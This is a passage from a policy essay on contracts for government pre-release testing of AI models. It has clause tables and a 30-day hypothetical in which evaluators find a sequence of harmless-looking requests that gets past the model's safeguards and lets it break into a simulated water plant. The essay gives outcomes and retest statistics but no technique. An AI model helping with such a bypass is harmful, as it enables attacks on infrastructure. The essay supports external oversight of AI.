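| 4. Records | Internal tests for the same dangers, the release log, and staff to explain them | The access logs at the Royal Free, and Anthropic's resident evaluators. None gives a government a developer's training records |
| 5. Publication | The agency writes the report; the company has five working days to remove secrets, but not findings | NIST's template for the review, though it allows 30 days; DeepMind's health panel for the freedom to speak |
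| 6. Response to findings | A reply in two working days, a repair, a retest, and a 15-day delay if the retest fails | None for the delay. OpenAI's one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent was not a known contractual duty |
| 7. Exit | 30 days' notice, but a test under way continues and a third party keeps a sealed copy | NIST's template for the notice; procurement contracts for continuing; Celera's escrow copy |

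The first clause should start the 30 days only when the evaluators have received everything, so that a late delivery delays the company instead of shortening the evaluators' time. The sixth clause needs a pass mark that both sides agree on before the test. Otherwise they will be arguing a week before launch about what counts as serious.

The agreement also needs a penalty that an agency can apply without going to court. The Human Genome Project, for example, limited each centre's new claims according to how much data the centre had already released. An agency could similarly make a company's place in the next classified research project depend on its conduct in the last test, though this would work only on companies that wanted the place.

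### Thirty days with an invented model

Suppose a company signs this agreement and delivers a model that it plans to release on day 31. Under the agreement, the finished product passes if no more than 1% of attempts to misuse it for a cyberattack succeed. On day 20 an evaluator finds a sequence of harmless-looking requests that gets past the safeguards. The model then breaks into a simulated water plant in 6 of 20 attempts.

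| Day | Next step | What could compel the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It delivers both versions, and the two sides record their hashes | The contract; the clock does not start until it does |
| 20 | The agency reports the finding | Nothing needed; this is the agency's duty |
| 22 | It replies and hands over its own cyber tests | The contract, if it cooperates. **Only a statute** could provide a penalty for refusing that does not depend on its having signed |
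| 24 | It sends a repaired version | The contract, and its own interest |
| 26 | The agency runs 300 new attempts, and 9 succeed | The contract guarantees the retest |
| 27 | It agrees to delay the release by 15 days | The contract, if it keeps its word |
| 29 | It changes its mind and gives notice | The contract keeps the test copy available, but **only a statute** could give the agency its own power to stop the release |
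| 31 | It releases the model | **Only a statute** could let the agency order a withdrawal |

The retest needs 300 attempts because a much smaller one could easily miss a low success rate. If 20 attempts all failed, the agency could rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 14%, whereas 300 failures would let it rule out rates above about 1%. If each attempt takes two hours and the agency can run 25 at once, the retest takes a day.

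The company has a case on day 29. Its repair seems to have cut the success rate from about 30% to 3%, and it can argue that its abuse filters would catch anyone who kept trying. The agency can reply that an attacker with 100 independent attempts would still succeed at least once about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95

The attacker could also spread the attempts over many accounts. The agency has the better argument on these figures, and the company agreed to the pass mark. But a contract only lets the agency sue the company for breaking its promise. The agency could ask a court for an emergency order, which the judge might refuse, or for damages, which would arrive long after the release.

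Existing laws would not handle the situation well either. The Commerce Department might send another export letter like the one in June, but its legal basis would again be open to challenge. The European Commission could protect only the European market, and only if it found an apparent breach of the Act. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not stop the release if the company had given the Energy Department everything it asked for. Amodei's proposal would let an agency block the release, but Congress would have to enact that power before day 29.
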